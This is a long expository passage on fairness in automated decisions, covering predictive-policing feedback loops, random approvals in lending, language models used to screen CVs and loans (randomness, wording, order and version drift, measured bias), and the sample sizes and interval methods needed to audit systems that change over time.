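If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer should spend half the time in each. But the share of red balls, which determines how often the officer visits one of the areas, settles at a random value whose odds depend only on how many balls of each colour the urn held at the start. If it started with one of each, every share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, and the police never find out that the crime rates are the same.

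If the rates differ even slightly, the officer eventually spends all their time in one area. Suppose a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in North and 11% in South. When the urn is evenly split, the next ball added is black (for South) with probability 0.11 / (0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%. That would be the right share of patrols for South, but South's share grows beyond it. Once 60% of the balls are black, the next one added is black with probability 62.3%. This probability is always higher than the current share of black balls, so that share keeps rising towards 100%.

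This result describes the very long run. With rates this close and one ball of each colour at the start, South's share on the average path would rise from 50% to 90% only after more than 30 billion recorded crimes. In a real city, the starting records would matter far more than the one-point difference in crime.

The loop runs much faster when the rates differ more and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with drug-crime records from Oakland, California, and separate estimates of drug use. One area had 609 recorded incidents and another had 7, although estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high in the first. If patrols had been proportional to estimated drug use, officers would have gone to the first area 61% of the time. Within 1,000 simulated days, they were going there all the time under the urn model.

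Crimes that residents report weaken the loop, because they enter the records wherever the officer is. Suppose visits uncover crime 10% of the time in North and 30% in South, and reported and discovered crimes count equally. South should get 75% of patrols, and the formula in the paper gives it 82%. This calculation assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which areas that reported less crime received fewer predicted hotspots, whatever their actual crime rate.

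Ensign and colleagues propose discarding discovered crimes in proportion to how often police visit the area. If officers go to North 90% of the time, the police discard 90% of the crimes discovered there and 10% of those discovered in South. If crime rates are equal, North then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 of the rate to the data, and South contributes the same amount, 0.1 × 0.9. The police need to change only the data they feed into the software. In simulations with PredPol, a widely used commercial system, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right shares. But the correction works only if a visit is equally likely to uncover a given crime in either area. If officers search people more aggressively in North, its records will still be inflated.

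Evidence from real deployments is more limited. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026) reports that an investigation by the news organisation The Markup found PredPol often made orders of magnitude more predictions for neighbourhoods that were not mostly white. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) adds that the software largely avoided white neighbourhoods. This is strong evidence of unequal targeting, but biased records from before the software was introduced could have caused the disparity without a feedback loop.

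A randomised trial in Los Angeles found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the hotspots and days when human analysts did. Semsar and colleagues point out that the trial did not examine where patrols became concentrated after long use. The trial also compared the algorithm with analysts who may have had the same bias.

A study that simulated 300 days of policing with Baltimore's crime records suggests that feedback loops are not specific to predictive software. Ordinary hotspot mapping, which sends officers wherever recent crimes cluster, also produced one. The predictive software, PredPol, was usually fairer and more accurate than hotspot mapping over the period. The study concludes that PredPol's bias grew faster, but the racial gap in police presence, one measure of bias, changed fastest in most settings under hotspot mapping based on the last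 month's crimes. In some runs, the extra patrols went to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of the bias depends on the city and its records.

### Approving some people at random

A lender that starts with too strict a threshold may likewise never correct it, as Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues prove in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (2019). Many learning methods change a rule only when it makes mistakes on the training data. If everyone the lender approves repays, the data contain no mistakes, and the lender keeps rejecting people who would also have repaid. In an example based on US credit scores, a bank that started with a threshold of 650 or higher learned a nearly useless rule, however much data it collected.

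The remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of approval. These random approvals are meant to gather information, unlike the lotteries discussed earlier, which are meant to treat weaker claims fairly. Deciding every case by coin toss would provide ideal data, but Kilbertus and colleagues call it unacceptable, since a court would have to release defendants at random. A small chance of approval is enough in principle. The lender can also keep approving everyone it expects to repay and randomise only among the rest.

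Suppose the invented lender approves 5% of the people it would otherwise reject, 22 in group A and 28 in group B. On average, 6 of the 22 and 4 of the 28 repay. Each of these borrowers represents 20 rejected applicants, so the lender estimates that 120 rejected applicants in group A and 80 in group B would have repaid. Both estimates are correct, and the lender can now calculate its true-positive rate, which is 80% in each group.

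The estimate is unbiased but imprecise. In a given year, 2 or 6 of the 28 might easily repay instead of 4, which would put group B's true-positive rate at 89% or 73%. To get a more precise estimate, the lender would have to pool several years of results or approve more people at random. Pooling works only if the applicants and the model stay much the same, so a lender that retrains every year may never have a precise figure for its current model.

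Random approval also costs the lender money, because 40 of its 50 extra loans default. At Monedo, the 1,967 random approvals led to about 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary approvals would have. The ten borrowers who repay get loans they would otherwise have been wrongly denied, but the 50 borrowers as a group are worse off. If repaying adds 75 points to a credit score and defaulting subtracts 150, as in the model used earlier, they lose a net 5,250 points. Members of group B lose 3,300 of these points, because the lender rejects more of them and fewer of those it rejects can repay.

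*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies how the burden of experimenting, such as receiving a worse treatment in a trial, falls on different groups. Policies that minimise the total burden put as much of it as they can on the most disadvantaged groups. Baek and Farias also derive policies that share the burden more fairly with a small loss of efficiency, and illustrate them with doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for patients of different races and ages.

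### An algorithm that learns without seeing every outcome

SELLF, an algorithm by Valdrighi and colleagues, combines a second model with random approval. It uses reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The algorithm receives one penalty when the observed gap between groups grows too large, and another when the people it rejects become too different from those it has approved. The second penalty pushes it to approve some applicants of every kind, which limits the second model's errors.

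The algorithm was tested in a simulated lending market, where applicants had credit scores from 1 to 10 that rose by one after repayment and fell by one after default. It was compared with algorithms that included a version of an existing fairness algorithm that was given every applicant's true outcome, even after a rejection. Each algorithm started with funds of 1,000.

| Algorithm | True-positive-rate gap | Funds |
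|---|---|---|
| Seeks profit only | 38 points | 1,625 |
| Three algorithms that check fairness on approved applicants | 30 to 41 points | 1,627 to 1,630 |
| Existing fairness algorithm that sees all outcomes | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |
| SELLF, rejecting the least likely applicants outright | 5 points | 1,326 |

The three algorithms that checked fairness on approved applicants did little or no better than the one that ignored fairness, as expected from the proof about the zero gap. SELLF's gap was either the same as that of the algorithm with access to all outcomes (5 points, according to the paper's text) or smaller (3 points, according to its table). The two algorithms also differ in how they learn, so this doesn't mean that hidden outcomes are an advantage. Valdrighi and colleagues attribute SELLF's higher earnings to its approval of riskier applicants. Fairness still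 reduced earnings, since SELLF gained 246 and the profit-seeking algorithm gained 625.

The results were weaker in a simulation of school admissions, where the aim was to equalise the share of qualified students in each group. SELLF and the algorithm with full information both ended with a gap of 12 points, and no algorithm reached the target of 5. In a simulation of bail decisions, the accuracy gap was 5 points for SELLF and 8 for the algorithm with full information.

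All three simulations started from real data, but the researchers chose how people responded to decisions. SELLF also needed 500,000 training steps. At one decision per step, the invented lender, with 2,000 applicants a year, would need 250 years to make that many decisions. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that training a policy by using it on real people may not be feasible where the stakes are high, and suggest adapting the method to learn from past records. Those records would have to include approvals of people the lender normally rejects.

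## Language models as decision-makers

The systems described so far turn a fixed list of facts, such as income and length of employment, into a score and ignore everything else. Some employers and lenders now give the whole application to a language model, with written instructions to rate the applicant, rank a shortlist or recommend a decision. A language model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text and adds it. Any change to that text, such as rephrasing a CV or reordering the candidates, can therefore change the decision.

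### Why the same application can get different answers

Most language models choose their words partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible token and draws one. A setting called the temperature controls how much chance is involved. The odds between two tokens at temperature *T* are their odds at temperature 1, raised to the power 1/*T*. A model that answers "approve" 70% of the time and "reject" 30% of the time at temperature 1 would approve about 84% of the time at temperature 0.5, because the odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9. At temperature zero, it always takes the most likely token. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and one different word early on can lead to a different decision.

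Users can't always turn this randomness off. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol accept only the default temperature when reasoning is switched on.

Answers can vary even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an open model answered the same question 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave a birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The answers differ because computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects that order, so an applicant's result can depend on how busy the server is. Software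 that keeps the order fixed made all 1,000 answers identical, but in a speed test on a smaller model it took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software.

When a language model gives its decision in one word, rounding can change that decision only if "approve" and "reject" are almost equally likely. There are more chances for rounding to change the decision when the model writes a long chain of reasoning first.

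Ul Haq and colleagues measured the combined effect in hiring. They gave four models 572 CVs for 11 jobs and ran each model seven times. The models rated every CV on seven criteria, and a fixed formula turned the ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Two of the models, JEV and Laya, are "decision models", which output probabilities for preset answers instead of writing text. The last column comes from a separate set of 1,759 labelled CV-job pairs.

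| Model | Decisions that differed from the usual one | Top-five places that changed | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% | 0.65 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% | 0.64 |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% | 0.63 |
| Laya | 0% | 0% | 0.52 |

Shortlists were much less stable than separate decisions. Each job had 41 to 65 CVs for five places, so a small change in score could push a candidate below the cut-off, and tied scores made the shortlists even less stable. On a typical run, GPT-6 Luna's shortlist left out one or two of the five candidates with the best average scores. Laya gave the same results on every run but was barely better than chance at recognising suitable candidates.

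### What a small chance of a different answer does

Suppose the invented lender switches to a language model that usually makes the same decisions as its old model, but on any run has a 5% chance of giving each applicant the opposite answer. Two runs over the same 2,000 applications would give different answers to about 190 applicants, or 9.5% (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). But approvals would average 554 in group A and 446 in group B, and each number would typically vary by about seven between runs, which would change the group's approval rate by less than one percentage point.

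The noise also narrows the selection-rate gap from 12 points to 10.8, but only by making the lender less accurate. In both groups, the lender now approves 77% of good risks instead of 80%, and 23% of bad risks instead of 20%.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5.4 screened 1,131 research records twice under the same conditions. It kept 493 records the first time and 509 the second, a difference of only 16, but the two runs disagreed about 94 records.

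Randomness also favours people who apply repeatedly. If the lender ran the model afresh on every application, someone with a 5% chance of approval each time would have about a 40% chance of at least one approval in ten attempts.

The instability is unlikely to be spread evenly across cases. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the majority for that pair. But the verdict never changed for around three pairs in ten, and it went against the majority more than a fifth of the time for almost as many. Among loan applicants, the noise would likewise mainly affect borderline cases. If group B had more people near the threshold, its members would face more arbitrary decisions even if the average error rates were equal.

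### Wording and order

Language models that screen resumes can change their choices because of how candidates' qualifications are presented. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, wrote up the same candidates' qualifications in several styles and layouts. Llama-3.1-8B reversed 29.6% of its choices between pairs of candidates when only the presentation changed, and Mistral-7B reversed 41.4%. Both are small models from 2024, so these rates probably overstate the problem in current models.

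The effect was smaller in *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), which used reworded complaints about financial companies. GPT-4o-mini made different compensation decisions for two versions of the same complaint about 5% of the time. Some of this was probably noise, since 2.8% of decisions changed when the model reread the same text on a later day. Still, education and first language affect how people write, so a model that responds to wording could treat groups differently without any information about group membership.

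The order in which a model sees candidates can affect which one it prefers. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) built 210 CVs for 14 jobs by adding or removing particular qualifications, so they knew which of two CVs was stronger. They tested four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) at temperature zero. All four picked the stronger CV more often when it came second. Two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked it less than half the time when it came first.

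*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found a slight preference in the opposite direction. When five other models ranked four candidates, the one listed first gained 0.11 places on average. An employer therefore can't apply a standard correction for order and has to test its own model.

### When the supplier changes the model

An early and much-cited example of drift comes from a 2023 study of ChatGPT by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), they found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June of that year, with no change of version. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study compared openly different versions.

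Chauvin and colleagues looked for changes that suppliers had not disclosed. For more than four months, they sent a one-letter prompt every hour to 189 endpoints (addresses at which a supplier offers a particular model) and tracked the probabilities returned. They found 37 suspected changes, or about 0.9 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, and none occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method is very sensitive but can't distinguish a new model from new hardware, and the researchers did not test whether any change would have reversed a decision.

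*Auditing a Moving Target* (2026) separates version drift, where the supplier delivers the same model differently, from product drift, where it replaces or removes the model. Product drift can be large. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026), successive models judged submissions to a machine-learning conference. The acceptance rate fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus (183 papers) and by 53 points between two versions of Gemini (60 papers). No paper moved from rejection to acceptance. Rerunning the same version changed the verdict on at most five papers, so a model can give consistent verdicts in repeated runs and still have about half of them reversed by an update.

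Lowering the threshold would help a lender whose approvals collapsed after such an update only if the new version ranks applicants in much the same way as the old one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) warns that a new version may also reverse some rankings or stop distinguishing between close cases, and that average scores can't show which of these has happened. It proposes a check of about 200 calls on fixed cases before the new version is deployed.

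### Documents, memories and learning

A new document or stored note also counts as an update to the system, even though the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay the same. Many systems look up documents and add them to the prompt. If a lender's model consults the current lending policy, editing that policy can change the model's decisions. Some systems also store notes from earlier conversations and reuse them.

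A language model's stored memories can influence decisions they are irrelevant to. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, tested eight models that carry out tasks with software tools. They stored notes about a user's preferences, such as impatience or a dislike of spending, and set tasks where those preferences should not have applied. The notes distorted the models' actions in 38% to 83% of cases, compared with 5% to 12% for neutral notes. The researchers refined the 105 scenarios to provoke this failure, so it is probably rarer in ordinary use. *How Implicit Bias Accumulates and Propagates in LLM Long-term Memory* (2026) describes a related risk in recruitment and finance, where a system may absorb its users' prejudices as part of their personal history. For example, a loan officer who often complains about self-employed borrowers could make the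 system harsher on the next self-employed applicant.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) explains that suppliers normally train a model, freeze its weights, test it and release it. With continual learning, the weights would keep changing during use, so the model would drift away from the version the supplier tested. Errors would also be harder to undo. A lender can delete a misleading document or memory, but nobody has a reliable way to remove a particular lesson from a model's weights. The article reports that, as of January 2026, the most advanced models did not yet learn this way at scale.

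### How the size and direction of bias depend on the test

Researchers usually test for bias by giving a model pairs of applications that differ only in a name or another sign of race or gender. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that the result can depend on what else is in the prompt. In a hiring test with no company details and an instruction to avoid bias, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all favoured Black candidates, by 6 to 9 percentage points.

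This gap disappeared when the prompt made the models reason before answering, and returned when it also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Across all the tests, gaps reached 12 points and consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Removing phrases about diversity from Meta's text made little difference. Karvonen and Marks reduced the gaps in open-weight models to below 2.5 points by neutralising the internal signals associated with race and gender, but a customer who only rents access to a model can't do this.

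The direction of bias has also changed between generations of models. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran the same test on 14 models, using 24,024 pairs of applications for real American jobs. The oldest, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back applicants with typically white names 2.1 points more often than those with typically Black names. GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, favoured Black names by 0.6 points, and GPT-5.4-mini, from 2026, showed no clear gap. No model released since 2024 significantly favoured white names, and the largest gap in the other direction was 3 points. If an employer had adjusted its scores to offset GPT-3.5-turbo's bias and kept that adjustment after upgrading to GPT-4o-mini, it would have widened the newer model's gap. Only one of the 14 models dates from 2023, however, so the evidence on older models is thin.

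Other tests of recent models have also found little bias. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. The models usually recognised the bias test when candidates differed only in their names. They rarely recognised it when the researchers also varied the candidates' quality, and no gap between groups appeared in that case either. The prompts were minimal, so the study does not show whether adding a company description would still produce a gap in these newer models.

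Instability can also be mistaken for bias. In *HALF* (2025), changing only demographic details reversed 9.1% of Claude 4's decisions on CVs and 37% of those of a very small Llama model. These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each model gives a different decision on an unaltered CV. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a name or a demographic detail to shortlisted CVs, GPT-6 Luna dropped between 24.5% and 50% of them from its top five. But rerunning the model with nothing altered changed 29.6% of the places, and noise of that size could hide a real bias or look like one.

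There is less evidence on lending. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four small open models on 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications. The two applications in each pair had the same finances but different neighbourhoods, one mostly white and the other mostly minority. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably reduce the disparities between the two kinds of neighbourhood and sometimes enlarged them.

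### What the usual precautions remove and leave

Fixing the model version prevents planned replacements only until the supplier withdraws that version. Anthropic alone released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026. A fixed version can still run on different hardware or software, and it keeps whatever bias it had. A lender that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has more control and can also fix the random seed, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the seed controls only the sampling. Removing the rounding differences requires the slower software described above.

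Fixing the prompt removes the variation that staff introduce by rewording their instructions. This is worth doing because, in Yagubyan's study, a second prompt with the same meaning changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. It does not remove variation from the applicants' own wording or from retrieved documents. The fixed prompt may itself produce a gap, so the lender should test the exact prompt it uses.

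Running the model several times and taking the majority answer reduces random variation, and works best where the model already leans strongly one way. In the lender example, a vote of three runs cuts each applicant's chance of the unusual answer from 5% to 0.7%. Two rounds of voting would then disagree about 29 people, compared with 190 for two single runs. But an applicant whom the model approves 60% of the time still has about a one-in-four chance of losing a vote of eleven, and if the model approves an applicant half the time, the result of the vote is still random. A close split at least shows the lender which cases are borderline.

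Yagubyan estimates that it takes 11 runs on average, and 15 for the least stable cases, to have a 95% chance of matching the majority verdict of 50 runs. At the prices Ul Haq and colleagues report, 11 runs on each of 1,000 CVs would cost about $9 with GPT-6 Luna and $106 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Voting can also improve accuracy. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), a vote of three runs agreed with human judgments better than a single run did on average, while switching off sampling made agreement worse.

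Taking a majority vote across repeated runs of a model can't correct an error that most runs share. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), a study of models that judge computer code, found that irrelevant cues such as positive sentiment sometimes made verdicts more consistent by shifting them all in the same direction.

With structured scoring, the model rates each applicant separately on set criteria, and a formula combines the ratings. This avoids the order effects of side-by-side comparison and shows differences that a yes-or-no answer would miss. In one of Roy and colleagues' tests, MiniMax-M3 shortlisted a software engineer's CV every time, even after they removed three required qualifications, but the removal lowered the CV's average score from 72 to 59.5.

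The ratings can still be wrong or unstable. When Roy and colleagues asked models to check for each qualification, the models noticed that a required one was missing between 26% (MiniMax-M3) and 87% (DeepSeek-V4-Pro) of the time. GPT-6 Luna's changing shortlists also came from structured scores. A threshold doesn't transfer between models. The score that best separated a model's acceptances from its rejections was 53 for one model and 73 for two others.

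### Whether people would be more consistent

A language model may still be more consistent than the people it replaces. GPT-6.1 Sol gave its usual decision on a CV 98.3% of the time. Yagubyan cites research in which people comparing machine-written texts disagreed about 20% of the time. Trained judges, as described earlier, also sometimes depart from their own past decisions.

These figures somewhat overstate the models' consistency relative to people's, because running one model twice is like asking the same person twice. It is fairer to compare disagreement between people with disagreement between models, and Yagubyan's two models reached the same majority verdict in only 76% of cases. After allowing for chance, their agreement was within the range that earlier studies found for people on subjective tasks. The tasks also differed, so the comparison is rough. More uniform decisions would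 also have the drawback described earlier, that a shared model repeats its mistakes.

The comparison on bias is closer, because Gao and colleagues modelled their test on a field experiment with 108 large American companies. The callback rate in that experiment was 1.6 percentage points higher for applicants with white names than for equally qualified applicants with Black names. GPT-5.4-mini favoured applicants with Black names by 0.1 points, a gap indistinguishable from zero. On a bare yes-or-no test, the model therefore treated the two groups more equally than those employers did, but the results of Karvonen and Marks caution against assuming the same for a full hiring prompt.

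Models are also easier to test than people. A lender can run a model on last year's applications dozens of times, changing a single detail each time, whereas loan officers would soon recognise the files.

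## What an audit can show about a system that keeps changing

An audit checks a system's fairness on a defined sample, for a defined population and period. Its precision depends mainly on how many people from each group are in the sample and, for error rates, on how many of them have known outcomes. If a system changes every month, each version may be replaced before there is enough of this data to audit it. A lender can rerun its model on old applications, but this doesn't add new applicants or repayment records.

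### How many people an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate the invented lender's true-positive-rate gap to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. This means that if the auditor repeated the audit many times with new samples, about 95% of the estimates would fall that close to the true gap. The lender approves 80% of good risks in both groups. With *n* good risks from each group, the typical sampling error of the estimated gap is √(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / *n*), and the margin at 95% confidence is 1.96 times as large. A margin of 0.05 requires about 490 good risks from each group.

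Only 40% of group B's applicants are good risks, so the auditor needs about 1,230 applicants from group B, all with known outcomes. A lender with 1,000 group B applicants a year would need almost 15 months to receive that many. A larger lender with 300 a month would need about four months, and would use four versions of its model in that time if it retrained monthly. A single month's applicants, with 300 from each group, would give a margin of error of about 9 points. These figures don't include the time borrowers take to repay or default, and they don't account for rejected applicants, whose outcomes the lender never learns.

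Halving the margin of error to 2.5 points quadruples the required sample, to about 4,900 applicants from group B. The selection-rate gap is easier to measure because a margin of 5 points requires about 760 applicants per group and no outcome data.

The larger lender could pool its four months of decisions, but the result would describe an average of four versions. If two versions had a 10-point gap in favour of group A and two had a 10-point gap in favour of group B, the pooled gap would be close to zero. The lender could instead run each new version on a fixed set of past applicants whose outcomes it already knows. This tests the current version immediately, but past applicants may differ from current ones.

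Small subgroups can be impossible to audit. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates group sizes below which a statistical test cannot detect any disparity, however large. Suppose the lender approves all 13 good risks in some subgroup, compared with 80% of good risks elsewhere. Even this result, the most favourable possible for 13 people, would happen by chance 5.5% of the time without any favouritism (0.8 to the power of 13), which just misses the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

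Statisticians are looking for ways to audit fairness with fewer known outcomes. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) simulates audits that estimate the true-positive-rate gap from 1,000 people with known outcomes and 20,000 without. These methods are harder to apply to lending, because the lender's decisions determine whose outcomes are missing.

When a sample is too small to settle a verdict, minor technical changes can reverse it. Zhang and Chu ran fixed models under different numerical settings and passed each model if its gap stayed below 5 points. For 17 verdicts, the 95% interval around the gap included this threshold, and changing the settings reversed six of them. None of the other 43 verdicts, where the interval excluded the threshold, changed. This comparison is only a rough guide, because Zhang and Chu split the verdicts this way after seeing the results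 and many of the verdicts use the same records.

The auditors and engineers whom Brecker and colleagues interviewed also said that assessors may have too little time between learning cycles to work out what has changed, and that they often have to reassess the whole system because new data can affect any part of it. Some organisations avoid continuously learning systems for this reason. Brecker and colleagues also advise against giving an assessment a fixed validity period, such as three years, even when nobody changes the system. They cite the grocery service Instacart, whose model for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products fell from 93% accuracy to 61% in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped.

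### Comparing an updated model with a frozen one

A lender that wants to show that updating has made its model fairer has to compare the old and new versions on the same people. Ceross and Zhu study how reliable such comparisons are over a series of updates. In their setup, the organisation keeps a frozen copy of its first model. In each reporting period, the frozen model and the current version score the same newly sampled people, whose records developers have not used to train the model or to decide on updates. The auditor measures the size of each model's gap between groups, ignoring which group is ahead, and subtracts the frozen model's gap from the current version's. The auditor then averages these differences over all periods.

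An average of this kind can hide a recent decline in fairness. If the updated system's gap is 3 points narrower than the frozen version's in each of the first five periods and 3 points wider in each of the last five, the average difference is zero, even though the version now in use is less fair than the frozen one.

Testing both models on the same people often makes the comparison more precise, because an unusual sample tends to distort both gaps in the same way. In one of Ceross and Zhu's simulations, agreement between the two models about individuals roughly halved the variance of the result. But agreement helps only if the same group is behind under both models. When the update reversed which group was behind, agreement raised the variance by about 50%.

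### Why audits overestimate small gaps

Suppose a model treats two groups identically. One audit might by chance find group A ahead by 2 points, and the next might find group B ahead by 2 points. These results correctly average to zero, but an auditor who records only the size of the gap writes down 2 points both times. Sampling error thus makes small gaps look larger than they are. The invented lender's true-positive-rate gap is zero, yet the gaps recorded in audits with 490 good risks per group would average about 2 points.

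The error is much smaller when the true gap is large, because chance then rarely puts the wrong group ahead. The errors in the two models' estimated gaps therefore may not cancel when an auditor subtracts one gap from the other. In Ceross and Zhu's example, the frozen model approves 50% of qualified people in both groups, and the updated model approves 50% in one group and 55% in the other, so the update opens a gap of 5 points. With 500 qualified people from one group and 2,000 from the other, audits overestimate the frozen model's gap by 1.99 points on average and the updated model's by 0.04. The average estimate of the increase is therefore 5.04 − 1.99, or 3.05 points.

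Smaller samples hide even more of the change:

| Qualified people per period, smaller and larger group | True increase in the gap | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 and 100 | 5 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 and 400 | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| 500 and 2,000 | 5 points | 3.0 points |

Audits also understate improvements, for the same arithmetic reason. If the update had closed a 5-point gap, the largest of these audits would have shown an average reduction of about 3 points.

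Averaging an audit over ten periods cuts the spread of the estimates to about a third, but they still centre on 3.05 instead of the true value of 5. When Ceross and Zhu simulated 2,000 such audits, a common type of 95% interval contained the true value only 12% of the time. The audits were still useful for detecting the direction of the change, since 58% correctly showed that the gap had grown and none gave a wrong result for the direction.

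An auditor can avoid much of this error by keeping the sign of the gap, which shows which group is ahead. Estimates of the signed gap are correct on average. Ceross and Zhu also want every audit to report each group's rates under both models.

### More verdicts and more mistakes

To reach a verdict, an auditor has to decide how large a change matters and how to express the uncertainty. Ceross and Zhu use a margin of half a percentage point. If the whole interval lies above +0.5, the auditor concludes that updating has widened the gap. If it lies below −0.5, the auditor concludes that the gap has narrowed. If it lies between them, the auditor concludes that any change was small. Otherwise, the audit is inconclusive.

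The intervals come from the bootstrap, a method that repeatedly draws new samples from the audit's own records and recalculates the result each time. A percentile interval covers the middle 95% of the recalculated results. A basic interval is the percentile interval flipped around the original estimate. If the estimate is 3 and the percentile interval runs from 0 to 4, the basic interval runs from 2 to 6. The percentile interval is then inconclusive because it includes 0, while the basic interval indicates a wider gap.

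Ceross and Zhu compared these methods on 2,000 simulated audits of true-positive-rate gaps. The audits covered 20 updating histories, each with ten periods and 1,250 people per period. The third method in the table is a basic interval calculated from smaller resamples.

| Interval | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Inconclusive | Wrong share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile | 78 | 3 | 1,919 | 3.7% |
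| Basic | 376 | 43 | 1,581 | 10.3% |
| Basic, smaller resamples | 508 | 64 | 1,428 | 11.2% |

Switching from percentile to basic intervals produced almost five times as many correct verdicts from the same data, but also 14 times as many wrong ones. In 13 of the 43 wrong verdicts, the auditor would have reported that the gap had narrowed when it had not narrowed by more than the margin. In one audit, the estimated gap fell by 1.9 points while the true gap grew by 2.1. The percentile interval was inconclusive, but the interval from smaller resamples indicated a reduction.

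The most cautious method, which combines separate worst-case limits for each group's rates, was of little use. Its interval always contained the true change in three simulated situations that Ceross and Zhu examined closely, but it was inconclusive in all 6,000 audits, including those where the gap had grown by 5 points.

No method was best in every case. In the earlier example, where the true increase was 5 points, basic intervals raised the number of correct verdicts from 1,161 to 1,808 out of 2,000 and produced no wrong ones. A lender that chose its method after seeing the results could therefore pick whichever gave the verdict it wanted. Ceross and Zhu want auditors to set the margin beforehand and justify their method for each case. Their simulations used only logistic regressions, so the error rates may differ for other models.

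An audit's result can also depend on how much each record counts. Ceross and Zhu used US census records from 29 states to compare frozen and regularly updated models that predicted employment. When every record counted equally, updating narrowed the gap in false-positive rates between Black and white people by 0.69 percentage points. When the same predictions were weighted by the number of people each record represented, updating widened the gap by 0.53 points. Updating raised the false-positive rate for Black people under both weightings, by 0.6 and 1.1 points respectively, so these errors became more common for Black people even when the gap narrowed.

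### Approving updates in advance

An auditor could work out beforehand which updates would leave a gap unchanged, instead of auditing each version after release. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, develop this idea for the selection-rate gap. The owner gives the auditor a sample of people with the current model's decisions and describes the class of models it might adopt, such as all decision trees up to a certain size. The auditor estimates the current gap and looks for models in the class that have the same gap, within a chosen tolerance. Ajarra and Basu call these models the prospect class. Weak auditing requires the auditor to find only one of them, while strong auditing requires all of them, so that the owner knows its full range of permitted updates.

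An earlier proposal required an updated model to repeat the old model's decisions on a set of test cases. The set had to be so informative that any model that passed would be almost identical to the original, leaving little room for improvement. Ajarra and Basu allow individual decisions to change as long as the gap stays the same.

Measuring a gap takes less information than learning the whole model. A model can approve or reject two people from group A and one from group B in eight ways, but these produce only five different gaps in approval rates. For example, rejecting everyone and approving everyone both give a gap of zero. Ajarra and Basu define a measure of the complexity of a class of models based on such patterns, and prove that weak auditing is possible exactly when this measure is finite.

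Guaranteeing a given precision can still take a large sample. For a list of 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, Ajarra and Basu's formula gives about 86,000 decisions if one takes its constants at face value. The invented lender would need 43 years to make that many. A list of a million models would need about 136,000, so a longer list adds relatively little. The formula covers the worst case, and much smaller samples may be enough in practice. Ajarra and Basu tested their method with 1,000 decisions on data about reoffending and about school performance, where the owner replaced a logistic regression with a neural network or a random forest. Their results table shows errors in the estimated gap of 2.3 points for reoffending and 0.8 for school performance, although they write in the text that the errors were consistently below 0.5 points.

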